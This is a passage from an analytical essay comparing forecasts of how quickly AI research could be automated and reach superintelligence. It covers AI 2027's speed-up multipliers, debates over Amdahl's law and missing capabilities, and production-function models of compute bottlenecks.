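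The forecast gives 56 calendar years as the upper end of the interval for the second gap, which is probably a misprint. At a 64-fold speed-up, 380 human-only years take about 6 calendar years, which fits the date of 2034 in the forecast's summary.

Lifland derived the 19 years from the time needed to get from an AI that matches the company's median researcher to a superhuman AI researcher. He assumed that reaching the first AI would have taken the equivalent of 10 years of research at the 2025 pace, and that people would need 5 more years to reach the second. Total research effort would then have grown from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The step from there to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so he required effort to grow by that factor twice, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19 years.

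Under this rule, a delay in acquiring research skills also lengthens the later work. If the step from the median researcher to a superhuman one takes ten human-only years instead of five, total effort doubles from 10 years to 20. The second gap requires two more doublings, from 20 to 80, so it grows from 19 years to 60. At a 64-fold speed-up, the extra 41 years add almost eight months. The last gap also grows, because Lifland measured it in steps of the same size. The simulation links the two estimates with a correlation of 0.8, so runs with a long first gap usually have long later gaps.

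The rule also explains why the intervals are so wide. Lifland's 80% interval for the first gap was 1 to 25 years, and repeated multiplication turns that into 2.3 to 380 years for the second gap and 2.4 to a million years for the third. The forecasters believe a million is probably too high, but they think software progress on a fixed supply of chips could conceivably slow dramatically before superintelligence.

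### Where the multipliers come from

The forecasters estimated that a superhuman coder would make programming about 100 times faster but speed up research as a whole much less. To estimate the overall effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered how a company with almost unlimited programming labour could get more out of its chips. It could give all of them to the most urgent project for a while, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they ruin a run. They multiplied their guesses for these and other effects and got an overall speed-up of 5.8 times. The forecasters settled on 5 after noting that they might have missed other benefits and bottlenecks.

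The same approach gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, and the forecasters rejected it because it felt too high. Two survey-based estimates gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. They were surprised that the two agreed so closely. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, and that factor comes from a survey of eight people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

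The forecasters extrapolated beyond the human range. The survey suggested that research taste alone would make a company of top researchers progress about 3.25 times as fast as a company of median researchers. Two steps of that size give roughly another tenfold increase, which brings the multiplier to 250. A further eightfold increase brings it to 2,000.

These choices affect the date at least as much as the list of missing skills does. Halving every multiplier would double the median takeoff from about one year to about two. Three FutureSearch forecasters gave a median of 11.5 human-only years for the second gap, well below Lifland's 19, but expected it to take one calendar year instead of 0.3 because they expected much less help from AI. Their medians imply a speed-up of very roughly 12-fold, compared with 64-fold in the table.

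### Delays that AI cannot shorten

Suppose an unforeseen problem adds ten human-only years of work. If it occurs just after the coder arrives, when research is five times as fast, it causes a two-year delay. Halfway through the last gap, the multiplier is √(250 × 2,000), or about 700, and the same work takes about five days.

The multipliers already include some allowance for slow experiments, but only as part of an average. A single wait that AI cannot shorten stays the same length however high the multiplier rises. At a 700-fold speed-up, a ten-month wait is as long as AI would need for ordinary research that would take humans alone nearly 600 years.

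Training a new AI from scratch could impose such waits. The research organisation Forethought examined this in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note it described as rough. If training runs initially last 100 days, the period of accelerating software progress takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. If they initially last 30 days, it takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and usually more than seven months. In the AI 2027 model, the median length of the last gap is only 58 days.

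Kokotajlo and Lifland knew of this problem but did not think it would prevent explosive progress. In their scenario, companies mostly continue training the AI they already have. That would avoid the longest waits, as long as no important improvement requires training a new model from scratch.

AI may also have to wait for real-world experience. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* gives the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, which began honking at one another at night in a rented San Francisco car park, a problem the company discovered only by running the cars there. Superintelligence has to exceed people at running businesses as well as at writing software, but the AI 2027 schedule leaves almost no time to try a strategy and observe the results. AI companies would need simulations good enough to replace most of that experience.

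### Would the same barriers have stopped the coder?

The main reason Kokotajlo and Lifland don't expect a longer first gap is that they assume the coder exists. They think most barriers that could prevent a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also have prevented a superhuman coder that year. If the coder has arrived, AI must already have overcome those barriers.

This is persuasive for skills that both jobs need. Large programming projects require an AI to choose an approach and to notice when it is on the wrong track, often without a test that could reveal the mistake. An AI that could not do these things would not be a superhuman coder. Second Thoughts reports that Lifland expects AI to learn this judgement from programming and then apply it to less clear-cut work.

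The argument is less persuasive for the forecasters' own examples of a scientific problem. An AI might learn to program from a huge number of examples but be unable to learn from the few that a new research field provides. It might also become an excellent programmer because tests can check most code, while nobody has a comparable way to score research ideas. Neither barrier would necessarily have prevented the AI from learning to code. The forecasters partly accept this, since they still give a scientific problem a 30% chance. Their argument supports a lower probability and a shorter delay, but doesn't rule out a delay.

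The argument also depends on the coder arriving early. If AI companies automate coding quickly, they have probably made a lot of progress with each unit of computing power and research, so the next steps should be quicker too. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave this as a reason to expect short timelines and fast takeoffs to go together. But he put only about a 20% chance on an automated coder, an easier milestone, by the end of 2027. The takeoff forecast therefore describes a case he considers unlikely, and a coder that arrived years later would give less reason to expect the remaining steps to go quickly.

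Kokotajlo is less sure that a late start implies a slow takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, he suggested that an AI coder that arrived later would have far more computing power available, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

The shared barriers are still on the path to superintelligence, but assuming that the coder exists moves them into the timelines forecast. For example, that forecast's gap for working without feedback covers some of the same judgement. Anyone who combines the short takeoff with a timelines forecast needs to check that the timelines forecast includes enough time for these barriers.

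### The objection from Amdahl's law

Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, questioned the size of the speed-ups in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Under Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if no more than 0.05% of the original work continues at human speed, which is about one hour in a working year.

Newman pointed out that building AI involves much more than designing and running experiments. People also collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and evaluate safety, and some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others. In Newman's view, Amdahl's law often becomes a serious limit at speed-ups as small as twofold, and expecting 2,000-fold is "pricing to perfection", or assuming that everything goes right.

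Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a simpler version of this objection. They answered that AI can change which work needs doing. If implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed that up, progress can still more than double, provided that AI chooses much better experiments. Newman replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but that good choices cannot make up for every slow activity. METR's 2026 model goes to the opposite extreme and allows no substitution between tasks.

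The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a different reply in the comments on Newman's post, arguing that each milestone should depend on the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman coder has to outperform engineers at every engineering task that could hold up the work. A superhuman researcher has to do the same for everything human researchers do. If some job still needed a person and slowed down the rest, the AI would not yet have reached the milestone.

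Greenblatt added that the AI need not be much better than people at every job. Superhuman researchers are 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than human ones, so on a task where they are only as good as people and extra copies don't help, they still finish 30 times sooner. As an example, Greenblatt imagined the 1,000 best mathematicians, each copied a billion times and running at 1,000 times normal speed. Greenblatt expected progress to be more than 1,000 times faster, even though mathematics also consists of many different tasks, because the copies could do all of them. AI research, unlike mathematics, needs computing power for experiments, so Greenblatt thought any limit on the speed-up after full automation has to come from scarce computing power rather than from tasks that AI does badly.

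Newman largely accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdrawing the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone and saying that "AI researcher" had seemed to mean something narrower. The reply is weaker for the first gap, because a superhuman coder only has to excel at engineering and people may still be choosing the experiments. But the forecasters already include that bottleneck when they reduce a 100-fold gain in programming to a fivefold gain in research.

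### The remaining disagreement

Greenblatt's definition answers the objection to the multipliers by making the milestones harder to reach. Greenblatt thought a superhuman researcher would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Newman pointed out that people would then have to create something close to a general superhuman AI without one to help them, and said longer human-only times might be appropriate. Increasing the first gap from 3.4 to 10 human-only years adds about eight months to the takeoff, not counting any effect on the later gaps.

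The length of the first gap is hard to estimate without knowing exactly what the AI has to learn. Newman could not find a public list of everything that goes into making a better AI model. Lifland said he had not put much effort into defining the range of activities and preferred to treat data collection separately. He expected research taste to matter most and to carry over well between fields, which would make the exact list less important.

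Data could still be a bottleneck. Forethought considered the worry that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It doubted that such shortages would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating, but an accelerating takeoff can still take longer than the AI 2027 model allows.

Newman also doubted that a company could achieve the later speed-ups with a nearly fixed supply of chips. Greenblatt thought that much better research taste and flawless implementation could make a given amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful for experiments. This assumes that research taste can keep improving far beyond that of the best people, and the evidence for that comes from differences between human researchers. Greenblatt still thought that the AI 2027 multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat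 too long, and on balance expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

Another dispute concerns how quickly returns to research diminish. Lifland's central figures imply that each doubling of total research effort produces about four doublings in AI's research ability. Davidson's estimate of the comparable number was 1.2 when the forecast appeared. Progress accelerates when the number is above 1, but at 1.2 it accelerates only slightly, and a modest further decline would end the acceleration. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that Davidson's method gives too little weight to entirely new abilities, because it relies mainly on how little computing power newer software needs to match older results.

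Newman had also argued that complicated projects usually take longer than planned. Greenblatt replied that any correction for this should apply to the estimates of how long the work would take humans alone, which were already long. Kokotajlo thought Newman's point was a reasonable criticism of forecasts that resemble plans. Lifland gave it little weight because his own past errors had been to underestimate the pace of progress. In the three years before the discussion, his median date for human-level AI had moved from around 2060 to about 2031.

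The AI Futures Project has since called its original estimate of diminishing returns crude, and its newer model gives a slower median takeoff. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put his own median time from automated coding to superintelligence at two years, with about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten.

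## Ege Erdil's long timelines: counting the capabilities still missing

The AI 2027 forecasters divided the remaining progress into many gaps, some only a month or two long. A coarser method is to count the few major capabilities AI still lacks and look at how often capabilities of that size have arrived before. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked on forecasts at Epoch AI, described this method in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker can do by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier.

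### One capability every three years

Erdil asked how many core abilities AI would need to transform the economy, and how many it had gained in the past 10 to 15 years. Besiroglu roughly estimated one major capability every three years. Over about a decade, AI had learned to play complex games such as Go and Dota, then to use language, and then to reason, write code and do mathematics. Training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over the same period, or about three for each capability.

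Besiroglu suggested that the capabilities still missing might include coherence over very long tasks, agency (pursuing a goal independently), and the ability to understand images, sound and other media as fully as a person does. Neither he nor Erdil derived a date from these possibilities.

At one capability every three years, three more would take nine years and arrive in 2034. But if each capability takes three orders of magnitude, they would need another nine. Besiroglu thought that only three or four orders of magnitude were left, enough for one more capability, before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

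A date of 2045 therefore depends on how fast computing power grows after that. If training compute kept growing tenfold a year, it would increase by another 3.5 orders of magnitude by late 2028. It would then have to grow about 2.2-fold every year to cover the remaining 5.5 orders of magnitude by 2045. Slower growth would push the third capability beyond 2045.

However, researchers were also inventing better training methods throughout the decade that Besiroglu counted. If they keep doing so while computing power grows more slowly, each new capability should need less extra compute than the earlier ones. Erdil doubts that they can, arguing that most important software improvements take large experiments to discover and work only in large training runs, so software progress would slow too.

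### Are the remaining capabilities harder?

Using the past rate assumes that the missing capabilities are about as difficult as the ones AI already has. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and Barnett discussed Moravec's paradox as a reason to expect them to be harder. The paradox is that computers often struggle with things people find easy, and the reverse. Evolution has had a very long time to improve abilities that almost everyone has, such as handling objects or changing a plan when something goes wrong, so AI may have further to go to match them.

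Erdil used chess to show what an ability looks like when evolution has not optimised it. Computers needed about a 100,000-fold combined gain in hardware and software to go from middling club player to world champion. People's brains differ very little in size or energy use, so a gap that wide suggests evolution did not optimise human brains for chess. AI passed through the whole human range in mathematics and competitive programming within about five years, but Erdil saw much slower progress in agency and no clear trend to extrapolate.

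His favourite illustration was an attempt by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to play the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude got stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon, even though it had read so much about the game that it could probably give good advice to a player stuck there.

Patel objected that AI might already have most of the necessary intelligence and need only some "unhobbling", a term he took from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Turning a language model into a competent chatbot had taken about 1% more computation, he said, and teaching it to reason had also taken little, so the same might be true of agency. Besiroglu replied that reasoning takes little extra computation only once you have a powerful language model. A team that set out to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have had to assemble tens of thousands of chips and trillions of words of text, and then make the model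 fast enough to be useful.

Besiroglu accepted that agency, too, might look simple in hindsight, but he and Patel disagreed about whether the groundwork for it already existed. Erdil pointed out that AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, had also looked like a foundation for general intelligence until people applied it to mathematics and got poor results.

### Twenty years without a list

Nine days after the interview appeared, Erdil published *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) in Epoch AI's newsletter. His forecast there, which did not count capabilities, gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance that it would take less than ten.

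In one calculation, Erdil extrapolated the revenue of NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, until it reached $20 trillion a year, roughly what the world pays for work that people could do remotely. At the average growth rate, that would take seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. He assumed that AI's growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling.

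Erdil wrote that the exact figure didn't matter for his conclusion because any slowdown would imply multi-decade timelines, but a rough calculation suggests that it does matter. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. All seven doublings take about 26 years if growth slows by 30% with each doubling, but about 12 years if it slows by 15%.

His other calculation compares the computing power of chips and human brains. He expected the first AI systems capable of all remote work to need at least as much computing power as the people they replace. If chips keep improving at the current rate, spending $10 trillion a year 20 years from now would buy about ten times the estimated computing power of all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips had about a two-thousandth of the human total.

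This kind of reasoning is arguably better than listing what AI cannot do. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, which assumed that computers could take over a job only if programmers could plan for every contingency. Machine learning removed that limit. By contrast, in 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power, extrapolated the improvement of chips, and predicted human-level AI in 2029, a date that still looks reasonable.

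### How an arrival rate turns into a date

Suppose three capabilities are missing and each has an arrival rate of 0.5 a year, which means an average wait of two years for each. If researchers can start on each one only after finishing the one before, all three take six years on average.

If researchers can pursue all three at once, any of them may arrive first, so their rates add up to 1.5 a year and the first takes two-thirds of a year on average. The remaining two have a combined rate of 1 a year, so the next takes another year on average. The last takes two more years, for a total of about 3.7 years. In a tenth of simulation runs, the wait would be longer than 6.7 years, compared with 10.6 years for capabilities that arrive in sequence.

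This saving requires extra effort. If the same researchers split their time among the three problems, and the rate for each falls in proportion, the combined rate stays at 0.5 and the average goes back to six years.

Allowing for an unknown capability also adds more time if the capabilities must be solved one after another. A fourth item that nobody has thought of, with the same rate, then adds two years. It adds only half a year if researchers can work on all four at once, although that is optimistic for a problem they have not yet noticed.

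Both the count and the rate depend on how a forecaster divides up capabilities. "Agency" could be one capability, or planning and recovering from mistakes could be two separate ones.

| How the missing abilities are divided | Rate for each, per year | Average time in sequence | Average time if pursued at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three capabilities | 0.5 | 6 years | 3.7 years |
| All three merged into one, same rate | 0.5 | 2 years | 2 years |
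| Each split in two, same rate | 0.5 | 12 years | 4.9 years |
| Each split in two, rate doubled to match | 1 | 6 years | 2.5 years |

If a forecaster divides past and future progress equally finely, the average time to develop the missing capabilities one after another doesn't depend on how fine the division is, because a longer list comes with a faster rate. The average still changes if the capabilities are developed simultaneously, so the forecast date can depend on how finely they are divided even when the counting is consistent.

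Besiroglu's rate depends on how he groups capabilities. He counted reasoning, coding and mathematics as one. Counting them separately gives five capabilities in about ten years, or one every two years, so three missing capabilities would take six years instead of nine. At his own rate of about one every three years, AI would have to be missing nearly seven capabilities in 2025 for the work to last until 2045.

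A constant arrival rate also means the forecaster learns nothing from waiting. After five years without a breakthrough, the expected wait for the next one is still two years. Real research produces partial successes and dead ends, and either should change the estimate.

### Patel's missing piece

Patel's list in 2025 was shorter than Besiroglu's. He thought the main thing AI lacked was the kind of continual learning a new employee does on the job. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) gives as partial evidence that AI companies were paying suppliers to build environments in which models practiced using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that there would be little point in training AI in these skills in advance if it were about to learn them at work.

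Companies might pay for practice environments simply because they already work, so their spending is weaker evidence than it seems. According to TheZvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the lack of human-style learning, and Amodei thought it probably didn't matter. He expected models to learn a good deal from the material available to them during a task, and placed this kind of learning somewhere between human short-term and long-term memory. He also thought that AI could automate software engineering even if it learned only from work that a computer can check.

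### Kokotajlo's workarounds

Daniel Kokotajlo takes the possibility of a missing capability seriously, but he thinks people who have claimed to identify one have a poor record. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 write-up, he described the previous decade as one in which AI overcame one supposed limit after another. He made a partial exception for continual learning and data efficiency. He would not have been very surprised if AI had come only a small fraction of the way to human level in either, though he also thought human level might be just a few years away.

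He doubted that AI research had to wait for the missing paradigms, because he saw possible workarounds. A company could pool the experience of all its deployed agents, so that each one benefits from far more examples than it has seen itself. To compensate for the lack of continual learning, the company could give agents huge collections of notes, retrain them regularly, and quickly build practice environments for new tasks. He expected that once AI had accelerated research in this way, it would soon help find the missing paradigms.

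If the workarounds are good enough, AI research can be automated without continual learning, even though automating everything else still requires it. Developing the remaining capabilities can then take much less calendar time because automated research speeds up the work, as it does after the superhuman coder in the AI 2027 takeoff model. That model still gives a 30% chance that research skills require an unsolved scientific advance, in which case workarounds would not help much.

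Kokotajlo also asked whether new paradigms could be represented as a yearly chance of changing the slope of the trend. To see how this differs from counting missing capabilities, suppose the remaining progress would take ten years at the current pace, and each year brings a 20% chance of a new paradigm that doubles the pace. The average time falls to seven years, but in about 11% of runs no new paradigm arrives and progress takes the full ten years.

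In Kokotajlo's version, progress continues without a breakthrough, and a breakthrough only brings the date forward, whereas in Besiroglu's version AI cannot reach the goal until the last missing capability arrives. Kokotajlo's version suits a trend that already leads to the milestone. If AI cannot reach the milestone without continual learning, improvement along the existing trend will not be enough, and the forecast must treat continual learning as a requirement. Kokotajlo did not rule this out, and his own forecast left a 6% chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2050.

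### Why Patel changed his mind

On November 13, 2026, Patel said he had moved towards Kokotajlo's view. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 the AI models that Patel had in mind could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 it solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel acknowledged the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. But AI had managed all this without those abilities,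 so a forecaster who had listed them as requirements for solving a famous problem would have been wrong.

Patel then argued that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand, so proving a long list of conjectures is only part of their job. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training method produces a better model, and they don't mind if nobody can explain why. Persistence and a wide knowledge of other people's ideas could therefore let AI make a lot of progress. As an example, Patel cited the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Many researchers had already recognised the value of its central mechanism, attention.

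He also had more direct evidence. Besides METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, he cited Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. The OpenAI figure shows how much researchers valued the agents, but it does not measure how much the agents sped up research progress.

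The analogy with mathematics is weakest for research that consists of long projects. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* recounts how the writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's own data to argue that AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process. Checking a finished proof also takes little computing power, while testing an idea for training AI can require a large experiment.

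Patel's reversal depends on the idea that AI research requires far fewer abilities than other work, which Erdil had already rejected. In his 2025 essay, Erdil argued that describing a researcher's job as writing code and reasoning about results leaves out many messy details. He concluded that automating the job should not be much easier than automating remote work in general.

It does not depend on AI being able to learn continually. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days after the essay, Patel (2026) still maintained that models were less productive because they lacked basic learning abilities. He called it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6, one of OpenAI's models, could automate all white-collar work. He still counted continual learning as a missing capability, but had changed his mind about which developments required it.

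TheZvi reviewed this and other revised forecasts that month in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreeing with their direction but considering many of them overdue. TheZvi also warned that some people were now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

By the time Erdil debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, he had become a researcher at Google DeepMind and his median date for full automation had moved to 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on November 27, Patel (2026) found their views closer than expected. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that better software alone would set off an intelligence explosion within three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected limits such as data inefficiency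 to "melt away relatively quickly" once that happened.

Erdil identified this feedback loop as the main difference between them. His estimate had risen since his 2025 essay, in which he gave about a 10% chance over a decade that AI progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much more computing power. The later estimate is at least as high for a much shorter period, though the two describe slightly different events.

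He had also changed his mind about one of the clearest tests of a missing capability. In the 2025 interview, Erdil said that AI still seemed very far from being able to pick up an arbitrary new game from Steam, an online games shop, and play it. Besiroglu said he would substantially change his view if AI finished such a game with no tutorials in the training data, or if OpenAI earned something like $500 billion a year. In the 2026 debate, Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. He had moved his date for full automation only five years earlier.

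Those positions can be consistent. Erdil's 2040 forecast already includes the successes he expects, so when they happen they should hardly change the date. He has also always said that jobs consist of much more than the tasks people use to describe them. In 2025 he expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of the year, but added that travel agents spend little of their time booking flights. METR has measured AI completing longer and longer tasks, which is evidence of progress on Besiroglu's first missing capability, but mostly in software, a narrower test than Erdil has in mind.

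His record gives a stronger reason to doubt the 2040 date. In November 2023 he thought AI would take about 40 years to be able to do any job that people could do remotely. His estimate was about 30 years by his discussion with Barnett in early 2025, and 20 in the April essay. The definitions vary a little, but every revision made the date earlier. Barnett asked why Erdil did not "update all the way" at once if the changes always went the same way. Erdil replied that he had not changed his mind often enough to be sure of a bias. He acknowledged that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics and, more importantly in his view, about AI companies' revenue. He has since moved the date earlier twice more.

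## Compute and unautomated tasks as limits on speed

A shortage of computing power for experiments, or research tasks that only people can do, could weaken the feedback loop that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about. A forecaster can allow for both without adding separate delays by using a production function, an equation from economics that gives the output from any combination of inputs. If one input in the equation cannot fully replace another, progress slows automatically when one of them grows much faster than the rest.

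### The formula and its ceiling

The usual choice is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is the combined research labour of people and AI. If all three start at 1 and the company divides its budget efficiently, the weight α is the share of research spending that goes on compute.

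The exponent ρ determines how well labour can replace compute. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs increases its compute per worker by σ%. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and compute limits progress however much labour the company has. At σ = 0, the company needs labour and compute in a fixed ratio, like bicycle wheels and frames, and extra labour is useless without extra compute.

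If compute stays at 1 while labour grows without bound, a negative exponent makes L^ρ shrink towards zero, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights of 0.5, an exponent of −1 caps progress at twice its starting pace, and an exponent of −0.155 caps it at about 87 times. With an exponent of −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project in which AI can speed up half of the work.

A limit on speed also sets a minimum calendar time. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to cross the last gap in their takeoff model, which would take humans alone 95 years, in roughly two months. The table gives the shortest possible time for several exponents, assuming equal weights and a fixed supply of compute.

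| Exponent ρ | Elasticity σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Ceiling | Shortest time for 95 human-only years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 48 years |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 17 years |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 | 3 years |
| −0.155 | 0.87 | 6.7 | 87 | 1.1 years |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | none | no minimum |

If the substitution parameter is −1, a hundredfold increase in labour achieves nearly all of the possible gain. If it is −0.155, reaching half of the ceiling takes more than a million times as much labour.

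Compute's weight, α, can move the ceiling as much as ρ does, although Davidson describes α as less important for his purposes. With ρ at −0.155, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 87 to 10, and reducing it to 0.3 raises the ceiling to about 2,400.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a commenter raised a related objection by imagining a world with as much compute as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee of an AI company. With equal weights and an exponent of −0.2, even billions of superintelligent AIs could make progress only 32 times as fast as Bob alone, which the commenter found hard to believe. The commenter argued that the ceiling is meaningful only if the weights reflect how scarce compute is at the starting point, and that it would be an "astonishing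 coincidence" if compute and labour were in balance today, when compute has been growing much faster.

### Davidson's 2023 takeoff model

Davidson had used the same kind of formula two years earlier, in a model of takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He guessed that training the second AI would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

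With rising investment but no help from AI, crossing that gap took about 12 years in his simulation. Help from AI cut this to about five. When he drew the inputs at random, the median fell to about three years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

How much AI helps depends on how far the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks. People can then do twice as much of the other half, and research output doubles if AI keeps up on its own tasks. Adding more AI raises output further, but only up to a ceiling. That ceiling depends on an exponent describing how well extra work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. Davidson's best guess for it was −0.5, which allows another factor of 4, for a total of 8.

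Automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating 20% gives a speed-up of 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% gives 4 to 64. By the same formula, automating 90% would give 10 to 1,000, so automating the last few tasks raises output far more than automating the first few.

Some tasks need machinery, which neither people nor AI can replace by thinking harder. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI with no additional machinery would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold. A footnote in his full *Takeoff speeds report* gives about fourfold for world output if technology is also held fixed. In software research, the equivalent limit is compute for experiments.

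Davidson varied each input from a cautious value to an aggressive one and ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff speed. The compute needed to train human-level AI had the largest effect, and the drag from unautomated research tasks had the sixth largest. He also expected takeoff to last about 30% longer than in his simulation, because he had left out the time needed to deploy AI and collect data.

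The model's dates, including a median of 2043 for automating all cognitive tasks, are now mainly of historical interest, but economists still treat partial automation in a similar way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: each chip does more research work, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. In Davidson's formula, only the shrinking share raises the maximum speed-up. If the share falls from 20% to 10%, the maximum rises from 125-fold to 1,000-fold. More efficient AI only brings research closer to the existing maximum. The paper's model does not cover shortages of compute for experiments.

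### Davidson's doubts about a compute limit

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback from better AI could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Their analysis used an exponent of 0, which imposes no ceiling.

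Epoch AI objected that inputs elsewhere in the economy are harder to replace. According to Forethought, Epoch's example was an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of the exponent ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

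He gave several reasons to expect a weaker limit in AI research. Most estimates measure what happens within a year or so of a change in the workforce, before firms have reorganised. Over longer periods labour replaces capital more easily, and a company full of fast AI workers might reorganise in days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Finally, the ratio of labour to capital in the data varies by a factor of only about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. That makes the estimates less reliable, but they could either overstate or understate the limit.

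Davidson also made an argument more specific to AI, that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't allow more of those. Davidson answered that algorithms had kept improving over ten years in which the world's capacity for such experiments fell significantly, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of compute. If labour could not replace large experiments at all, progress should have slowed. Growth in the number of researchers may have compensated, but that would mean some replacement is possible.

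Davidson also estimated the exponent by working backwards from the maximum speed of progress. He found it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than 10-fold, and he doubted that the limit was below 30-fold. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the process. He therefore thought the exponent was most likely between −0.2 and 0. Because this range follows from his judgement about the maximum speed, it provides no independent support for that judgement.

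Davidson concluded that compute was unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages. But the choice of exponent within his range makes a difference fairly early. With equal weights and 1,000 times the labour, research is about 32 times as fast at an exponent of 0 and about 10 times as fast at −0.2. With 100,000 times the labour, research is 316 times as fast at 0 but only 20 times as fast at −0.2. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year despite any compute bottleneck.

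*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, models the explosion in more detail than the 2023 model did, but leaves out growth in computing power and the effects of partial automation. The model has four main inputs: the initial speed-up when AI automates AI research, the returns to further research, the distance to the limits of software, and the loss from having many researchers work in parallel. A shortage of compute can enter the model only indirectly, for example as a smaller initial speed-up. In Forethought's summary, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

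### What AI companies' spending suggests

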